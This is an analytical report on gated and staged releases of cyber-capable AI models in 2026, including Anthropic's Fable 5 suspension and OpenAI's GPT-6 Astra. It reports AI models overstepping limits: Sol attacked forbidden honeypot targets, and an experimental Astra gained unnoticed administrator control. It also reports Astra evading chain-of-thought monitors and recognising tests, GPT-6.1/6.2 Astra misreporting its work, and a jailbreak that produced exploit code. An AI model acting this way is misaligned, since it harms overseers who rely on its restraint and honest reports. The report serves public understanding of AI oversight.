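The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It listed prices of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

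Anthropic described the model as a "gated research preview" and published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published a model card for a model it was not releasing commercially. Outsiders could read about the model's dangers in detail, but only the chosen organisations could check those findings by testing the model.

### Ten thousand flaws to fix

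Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. That is about 200 per partner, or at least 25 per partner each week. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and get it to users. Anthropic said this work had replaced finding flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity.

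Its announcement gave no figure for how many flaws the partners had fixed, which matters more for public safety than the number they found. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and a list of unfixed flaws would be useful to anyone who stole it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated.

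Anthropic responded by shifting some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. The company also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

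The expansion was time-sensitive because Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### Releasing Fable 5 to the public

In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to make Mythos-level capabilities generally available but knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough to do so. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later.

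The two decisions are compatible because Anthropic gave up much of the precision of its safeguards for Fable 5. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, because the same skills help attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each exchange and block anything that looks like potentially harmful security work. They block clear attacks, such as a request to chain several exploits together; ambiguous requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities; and some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so the public got the model's other abilities but lost some of its usefulness for ordinary security work.

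A wide margin also makes some jailbreaks less dangerous, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may receive only a harmless answer. Anthropic was more worried about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still warned that someone would probably find one eventually, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

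### The Commerce Department's directive

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

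The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies that may go to foreigners.

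The administration cited national security, saying hostile actors might jailbreak the models. The letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company later said the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

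Anthropic argued that this gave an attacker nothing new. It ran the same tasks on weaker models and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic said that government recalls over findings this narrow would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

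The comparison is a good answer to the claim that those particular results were dangerous, but it is less convincing about what else the technique, or a variation on it, might have unlocked. Outsiders had needed only days to get past part of a system that Anthropic had called its strongest, and a cautious official could reasonably want to know how extensive the weakness was before leaving the model online. Anthropic was also judging its own product when it classed the jailbreak as minor, although code that exploits a flaw is closer to an attack than a list of bugs is.

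The ban was poorly suited to the stated danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign spy can use an American's account. The department probably chose nationality because export-control law covers it and gave the department a power it could use the same evening. If Anthropic could have verified nationality instantly, millions of Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered unsafe.

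Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This history is some reason to suspect that the government treated Anthropic more harshly than it would have treated another company. The government's restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are evidence against this, although OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after it.

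### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it has fewer safeguards against misuse than Fable 5. On 26 June, the government approved access for a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than Fable 5's filters. The approval left out Anthropic's foreign partners, and on 30 June the company was still negotiating their access.

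To bring back Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

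The technical result of the shutdown was a repair that Anthropic thought was barely necessary and that made things somewhat harder for ordinary programmers. If Anthropic's tests were right, the repair barely made the public safer, because an attacker could already get the same help from other models.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered staff to work beside government testers, computing power for their research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That is a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

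Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones deserved urgent action. Its proposal has four criteria:

- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- How many different offensive tasks it works for.
- How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
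- How easily someone could learn of the technique.

The Amazon case shows why such a scale would help but might not have settled the argument. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak scores low on the first two criteria, since weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. But Anthropic had described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A method that simple could score high for ease of use, and other people might well discover it. The proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores, so careful readers could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

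### The June executive order

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that set up a much gentler system. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), he had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but postponed it. The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build two things.

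The first was a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The second was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

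The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to those other trusted partners, though people often describe them as a review before public release. A company following every step would let the government test the model for up to a month, then give it to selected partners, and release it to the public later. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last. Under the order, Project Glasswing would have started after a month of government access.

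Under the order, nothing in the section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval. This did not protect Fable 5, because the Commerce Department used export controls, which are a separate power. A developer could therefore decline the voluntary review and still receive a compulsory directive, so declining was riskier than it appears from the text of the order.

Even the order's process is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label, which the NSA applies using "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

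### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the most capable. OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

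OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios reports that the government had approved it. The difference matters because approval would let officials veto a customer rather than just know about it. Approval is the more plausible account because OpenAI was reportedly surprised by how severe the restrictions were.

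OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, companies, defenders and partners abroad. It said cooperating was the quickest way to reach a broad release in the coming weeks, while the administration worked out the details of the June order. The restrictions also covered Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had designed Luna to be fast and cheap. If the concern was Sol's ability to carry out cyberattacks, restricting the weaker models needed a separate justification.

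OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether honest users could still do their normal work under GPT-5.6's safeguards. Classifiers check the model's output for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as the model writes it. In riskier cases, they can pause the output while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. These checks sometimes delay or block honest users, and OpenAI planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks.

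Twenty companies could give useful feedback about delays and wrongly blocked code reviews within days. But like the first users of DALL·E 2, they were too carefully chosen to show whether the safeguards would stop criminals, so the developer had to get most of its evidence on attacks elsewhere. Before the preview, it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Outside experts continued to attack the model during the preview, but they could have done so without any customers using it.

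The preview probably helped the government mainly by giving it time to object. OpenAI had decided its next step before the preview opened, and Axios reported that officials supported the coming release unless the extra testing raised concerns. When the next step is already decided, a preview can still catch a serious fault, but only a fairly bad one will change the plan.

### What became of the order

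The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. The Next Web reported that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The tests and the threshold were classified. The framework was not, but officials kept it private. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). His open questions include which models it covers and whether a developer in the scheme may also share its models with foreign governments.

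The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether an organisation qualifies or why officials turned it away. There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a published one could guide attackers and developers could train their models to pass it, but those reasons don't apply to the criteria for partners. The paper also criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standards, and that another agency publish the partner criteria.

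By then the administration had also moved towards lighter oversight. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny envisaged in the June order. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) points out that the accord resembles the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained in 2023. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it helps create.

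On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government ended 2026 with a secret framework for reviewing models and a public accord that relied on companies to check themselves, and it still had the export-control powers it had used in June.

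### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

Although Anthropic objected to the directive, its 12 June statement said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed the executive order that month, set out what a law creating such a process might contain.

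He compared advanced models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass inspection. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. A government agency or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government could run them. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

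Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four dangers and to include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to identify the danger in Fable 5 and support its decision with an outside assessment. The department could also have acted against the model directly, without relying on its users' nationality.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a fault that appears after launch. Third-party testers had already examined Fable 5, yet the Amazon report still came as a surprise. If the jailbreak had been serious, criminals could have used it for weeks during a fair hearing with new tests. A workable law would probably need to let the government suspend a model for a few days in an emergency, then require it to produce its evidence. The June directive was similarly fast, but the government had no obligation to explain it.

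Amodei also has a commercial interest in compulsory testing, since it would apply to Anthropic's rivals and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. But his plan is hard to dismiss as purely commercial, because it would have given the government firmer power over Anthropic's own products than the June order did, at a time when its relations with the company were poor.

### What vetted access achieved

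Project Glasswing clearly found many serious flaws before attackers had a comparable model. How much safer this made people depends on how many defenders repaired in time, and the published totals aren't enough to determine that.

The programme also reached few organisations directly. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but the programme had about 200 partners after the June expansion, or at most one for every thousand. That ratio understates the benefit, because one repair to a widely used operating system can protect everyone who installs it. A small hospital running old custom software benefits much less from repairs to other people's code. The June order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain advanced models where appropriate.

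Anthropic initially decided who was left out. All 11 outside launch partners were based in the United States, and several were large enough to already have excellent security teams. Starting with them was defensible because their software runs on so many machines. The June expansion brought in more countries, but a Commerce Department directive then excluded foreigners for a reason unrelated to how well they protected the model. Foreign partners could probably still use the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover, but a water company abroad had learned that its access depended on US government decisions.

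OpenAI quickly closed part of the capability gap with Anthropic. According to Rowe's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview*, it opened a preview of its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders on 7 May. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, while producing about a third as much text. This was OpenAI's own measurement on one test, and Sol failed to produce a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox by itself, so it may still have been behind on the hardest tasks.

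However, the defenders' head start lasts until attackers can freely use a model of similar ability, for example because someone publishes its weights, so a rival with strong safeguards doesn't end it. Attackers may not get such a model within 80 days, but neither Anthropic nor the government controls when they do. Keeping Mythos from more defenders in the meantime therefore took away time that they could not get back.

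Anthropic still vets users, but has since made access easier to obtain. By mid-November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists could apply for the newest version through verification programmes. This version cost about a third as much as Mythos Preview had in April. Anthropic's ordinary models had also gained similar abilities. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, an earlier version that Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations. Whether a user can get this kind of help from Claude now depends more on which safeguards Anthropic has switched off for them than on which model they have.

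## GPT-6 Astra: one model with different capabilities for different users

OpenAI took a similar approach when it released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. Ordinary paying customers could ask Astra to check code for security flaws, but it would refuse to write a program that exploited one. Vetted testers could ask the same model for much more.

On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every task in which Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI had also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI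 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The company was already under scrutiny because agents it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved.

### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for several kinds of danger. Critical is the level above High, which an OpenAI model had first reached in cybersecurity in February 2026. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

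- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public between June and August, after the 30 April knowledge cut-off that The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives for Astra. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two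 flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI said a model this capable needed safeguards because criminals might use it, or it might attack something on its own while doing a legitimate task. Vetting users does little about the second danger, so OpenAI also had to test how Astra behaved and monitor its actions.

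### Who could use what

Selected organisations got Astra on 3 September, and other paying customers got it over the next few days. Approved defenders could apply for fewer restrictions through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI had divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

| Users | Access to Astra or related models | Help with security work |
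|---|---|---|
| Free users and those on the cheapest paid plan | No access to Astra at launch | None from Astra |
| Other paying customers | Astra | Defensive tasks such as code review, but not working attacks |
| Accounts OpenAI considered higher-risk | Astra | A wider range of refusals |
| Alpha testers | Astra | Advanced security work |
| Daybreak Blue | Astra, after the alpha testers | Authorised defensive work with fewer blocks |
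| Daybreak Red | Specialised security models | Authorised development and testing of attacks |

Daybreak members have to verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and make legal declarations. From 1 September, individual members also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes it harder to log in with a stolen password.

The share of requests a model completes can vary greatly between tiers even when its skills do not. In August, OpenAI gave its models advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removed the external filters but kept the model's trained refusals, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. But Sol did better than the Cyber version on ExploitBench under standard conditions, so most of the difference came from how readily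 each version complied with the requests.

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the alpha testers included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI would not name the companies. It had planned to add Daybreak Blue members later, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that approved Daybreak participants could use Astra for vulnerability research on launch day. The accounts are compatible if those participants were the alpha testers. OpenAI's September announcement gave no date for the wider Blue release, so it doesn't show how long the alpha stage lasted.

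### How often Astra refused

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI ran the fixed set of jailbreak tests that probably produced these figures. AI attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so the test is a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

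OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other filters that protect the public version, so a criminal using that version shouldn't expect an 8.5% success rate. But criminals can keep trying until something gets past the model, and the filters would then have to stop it.

### Whether Astra left its assigned task

OpenAI tested for unauthorised behaviour using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, in which agents must turn known flaws into working attacks. It set up a simulated version with "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding systems that the agent had no permission to attack. An agent that could not solve its task might try to cheat by breaking into one of them.

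GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had told the models to develop exploits and had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop them. The comparison is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to try this when given an impossible hacking task, but it does not show how often either model would do so in normal use, where few people assign such tasks.

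On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. Later results with GPT-6 Cyber, a security model based on Astra, support the warning. In a honeypot test without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided the forbidden target 99.93% of the time, failing about 7 times in 10,000. GPT-6 Cyber had extra training, so Astra may have a different failure rate, but a test with a few hundred attempts could easily miss failures that rare.

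Astra may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI considered good news could be a warning sign. Yeni Şafak reports that during internal testing, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not immediately notice. OpenAI trained and tested the model further before releasing it, but the episode is a reason to seek evidence from more than one kind of test.

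OpenAI also uses a separate monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and can stop the task if it detects unauthorised behaviour. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to attempt sabotage. Those conditions were artificial, but monitoring a model's reasoning becomes less useful as models get better at hiding it.

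### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can check claims about a model's hacking ability more easily than claims about its restraint. A software maker can test a reported flaw by trying to reproduce the attack. When OpenAI announced that Astra had found two new flaws in V8, it was still disclosing them to V8's maintainers, so the public could not yet check the claim. Evidence for the related GPT-6 Cyber was stronger by November, because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had classified 81 of the flaws that model had found as high-severity.

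Restraint is much harder to confirm, because testers have to look for behavior that might be rare. Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards. This is OpenAI's account of the review, and it doesn't include which tests officials ran or what result would have led them to object.

### The cost to honest users

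OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long term. They could slow or stop legitimate security work, tasks with no obvious connection to security, and long-running agents. ChatGPT and Codex users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for API customers the task would stop. That is a serious problem for a business with an agent running overnight. OpenAI's announcement included no estimate of how often tasks would stop.

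Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), even some vetted security researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate for Sol under Blue makes the complaint plausible, at least for researchers who need to develop attacks to test a system.

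### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI said it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users. These are faults in the model's behavior, so restricting it to trustworthy customers would not have fixed them. Even when working for an honest security team, the model could have attacked the wrong system or given a misleading account of what it had done.

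OpenAI held back only part of the generation. Its list of releases shows that GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company described as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and other work, came out on 29 September. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg reported that before the release, the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes other changes OpenAI made before it used Astra more widely internally. The company assessed the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Another reason for caution was that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the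 High threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

These changes made a misbehaving model easier to contain, but it is less clear that the model itself had improved. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. However, they were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

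Poor reporting was one of the two faults OpenAI cited as reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much worse in that version, but Bloomberg's account includes no test results for GPT-6.1. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions in GPT-6.2, so it released the new models before it fully understood the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading the chain-of-thought monitor in some tests, which makes the similar alignment scores less reassuring.

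### Twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected Daybreak Red customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in finding flaws, testing how attackers could exploit them and helping to fix them. GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra did not refuse them.

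The model's results explain why OpenAI was cautious. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Accounts differ on how many of the model's discoveries had been patched and were therefore safe to discuss. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all of them, while NDTV says Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes.

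PYMNTS reported that GPT-6.2 brought comparable capabilities to the open market less than two weeks later, and that banks therefore had to assume attackers had the same tools as their defenders. PYMNTS is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish between what a model can do and what it will do for a given customer.

The evidence on raw ability mostly supports PYMNTS. In its system card, OpenAI calls the GPT-6.2 models the most capable it has released for cybersecurity tasks. If OpenAI meant this literally, they are more capable than GPT-6 Cyber. In an internal test on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 50.5% at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's API price.

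GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a different test, so the scores do not show which model is better. The flaws in the V8 and Chrome test had also been public for months by November, and the gain would be misleading if GPT-6.2's training data covered them. The security company Irregular ran its own tests and, according to thezvi, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore likely has roughly the skills of GPT-6 Cyber, but no direct comparison confirms it.

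PYMNTS's account of access is much less well supported. OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's default restrictions and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. At launch, it planned to reduce refusals for GPT-6.2 Astra only for a smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red. Ordinary subscribers, whether criminals or a bank's security team, did not get the equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber.

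The safeguards still have to work, and early versions of the GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests, which thezvi thought only partly solved the problem. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a criminal had to get through an approval process or steal an approved account, whereas anyone with a paid account could start looking for a jailbreak in GPT-6.2. PYMNTS exaggerates how available the tools were, but it is right that many more people could now try to access them.

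### Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google at first restricted access to the whole of Gemini 4 Argon. According to BOL News, it gave the model to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program on 30 September and set no date for a wider release. Google planned to use the defenders' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, and said Argon would refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks. In early testing, Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide.

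Google later released Argon to consumers and businesses. Hindustan Times reports that this was a couple of weeks before the general launch of Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its models with Fable 5.2, so Carbon must have been out by 17 November. Argon's restricted stage therefore probably lasted no more than about five weeks.

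Carbon also went first to a small group of security experts, and the rest of the 650 partners in the Fairwind programme were to follow in stages. Google then opened the model to subscribers on its expensive AI Ultra plan and to paying API customers.

| Model | First users | Wider release | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | Most paid plans and the API by the following week | Advanced security work |
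| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders, 30 September | Consumers and businesses, probably within five weeks | Requests that could help with cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, 5 November | All approved Red customers, planned for the following weeks | The whole model, for everyone else |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected security experts | AI Ultra subscribers and paying API customers by mid-November | Same types of safeguard as Argon |
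| GPT-6.2 Astra | Most paid plans at launch, 17 November | Already widely available | Reduced refusals, for a small Daybreak Red group |

Many organisations need more than a few weeks to install fixes, so the value of such a short restricted stage depends heavily on whether the general version reliably refuses to help attackers.

Competition can also shorten the defenders' head start. Hindustan Times reports an ExploitGym score of 54.8% that appears to be Carbon's, higher than the 48.5% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Cyber. The companies may have run the test differently, and a benchmark score doesn't show what Carbon will do for an ordinary subscriber. But restricting GPT-6 Cyber gave OpenAI no control over how soon Google sold a model with similar skills.

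### When a restricted stage should end

OpenAI told reporters that it would give more Daybreak members access to Astra's advanced security abilities once it was confident the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. The aim is sensible, but nobody outside the company could use it to tell whether Astra was ready. BOL News and Hindustan Times do not report a more specific condition for Argon or Carbon, although Google may have set one out in its technical documents.

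A testable condition would state, for example, how many honest requests the safeguards may block and how long expert attackers must try without finding a universal jailbreak. The company could change the condition if it proved unrealistic, as long as it explained why.

OpenAI has published a little about what it learned from vetted users. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate work, and OpenAI raised the completion rate on its advanced requests from 57.3% with that model to 95.0% with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also said that using Astra internally had shaped the public version's monitoring. In the Daybreak example, OpenAI did learn from restricted access, but the lesson was about requests the model should have accepted. OpenAI says much less in its announcements about whether vetted users misused the models or found dangerous behaviour that its own tests had missed.

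Without a published standard, it is hard to tell how far commercial pressure affects the timing of releases. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI had recently dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was unhappy with the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that safety concerns can outweigh the schedule. But OpenAI did not say what score GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it.

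## The arguments for and against staged public release

OpenAI defends releasing its models in steps mainly as a way to learn. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, was safer than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, see its benefits and drawbacks for themselves and make rules for it. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, which made it reasonable to treat GPT-2 with far more caution than its abilities seemed to justify. It now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

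### Learning and adapting in small steps

Good evidence supports the claim that developers learn from use. OpenAI did not expect GPT-3 customers to send so much medical spam, and it had no test for the flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o within hours.

It is harder to check whether the public adapts. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to a danger that Amodei had worried about for years. He testified about it to US senators eight months after the launch. A private demonstration would probably not have had the same effect. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic restrictions could make things worse. On that view, people have time to adjust to each new system as it spreads.

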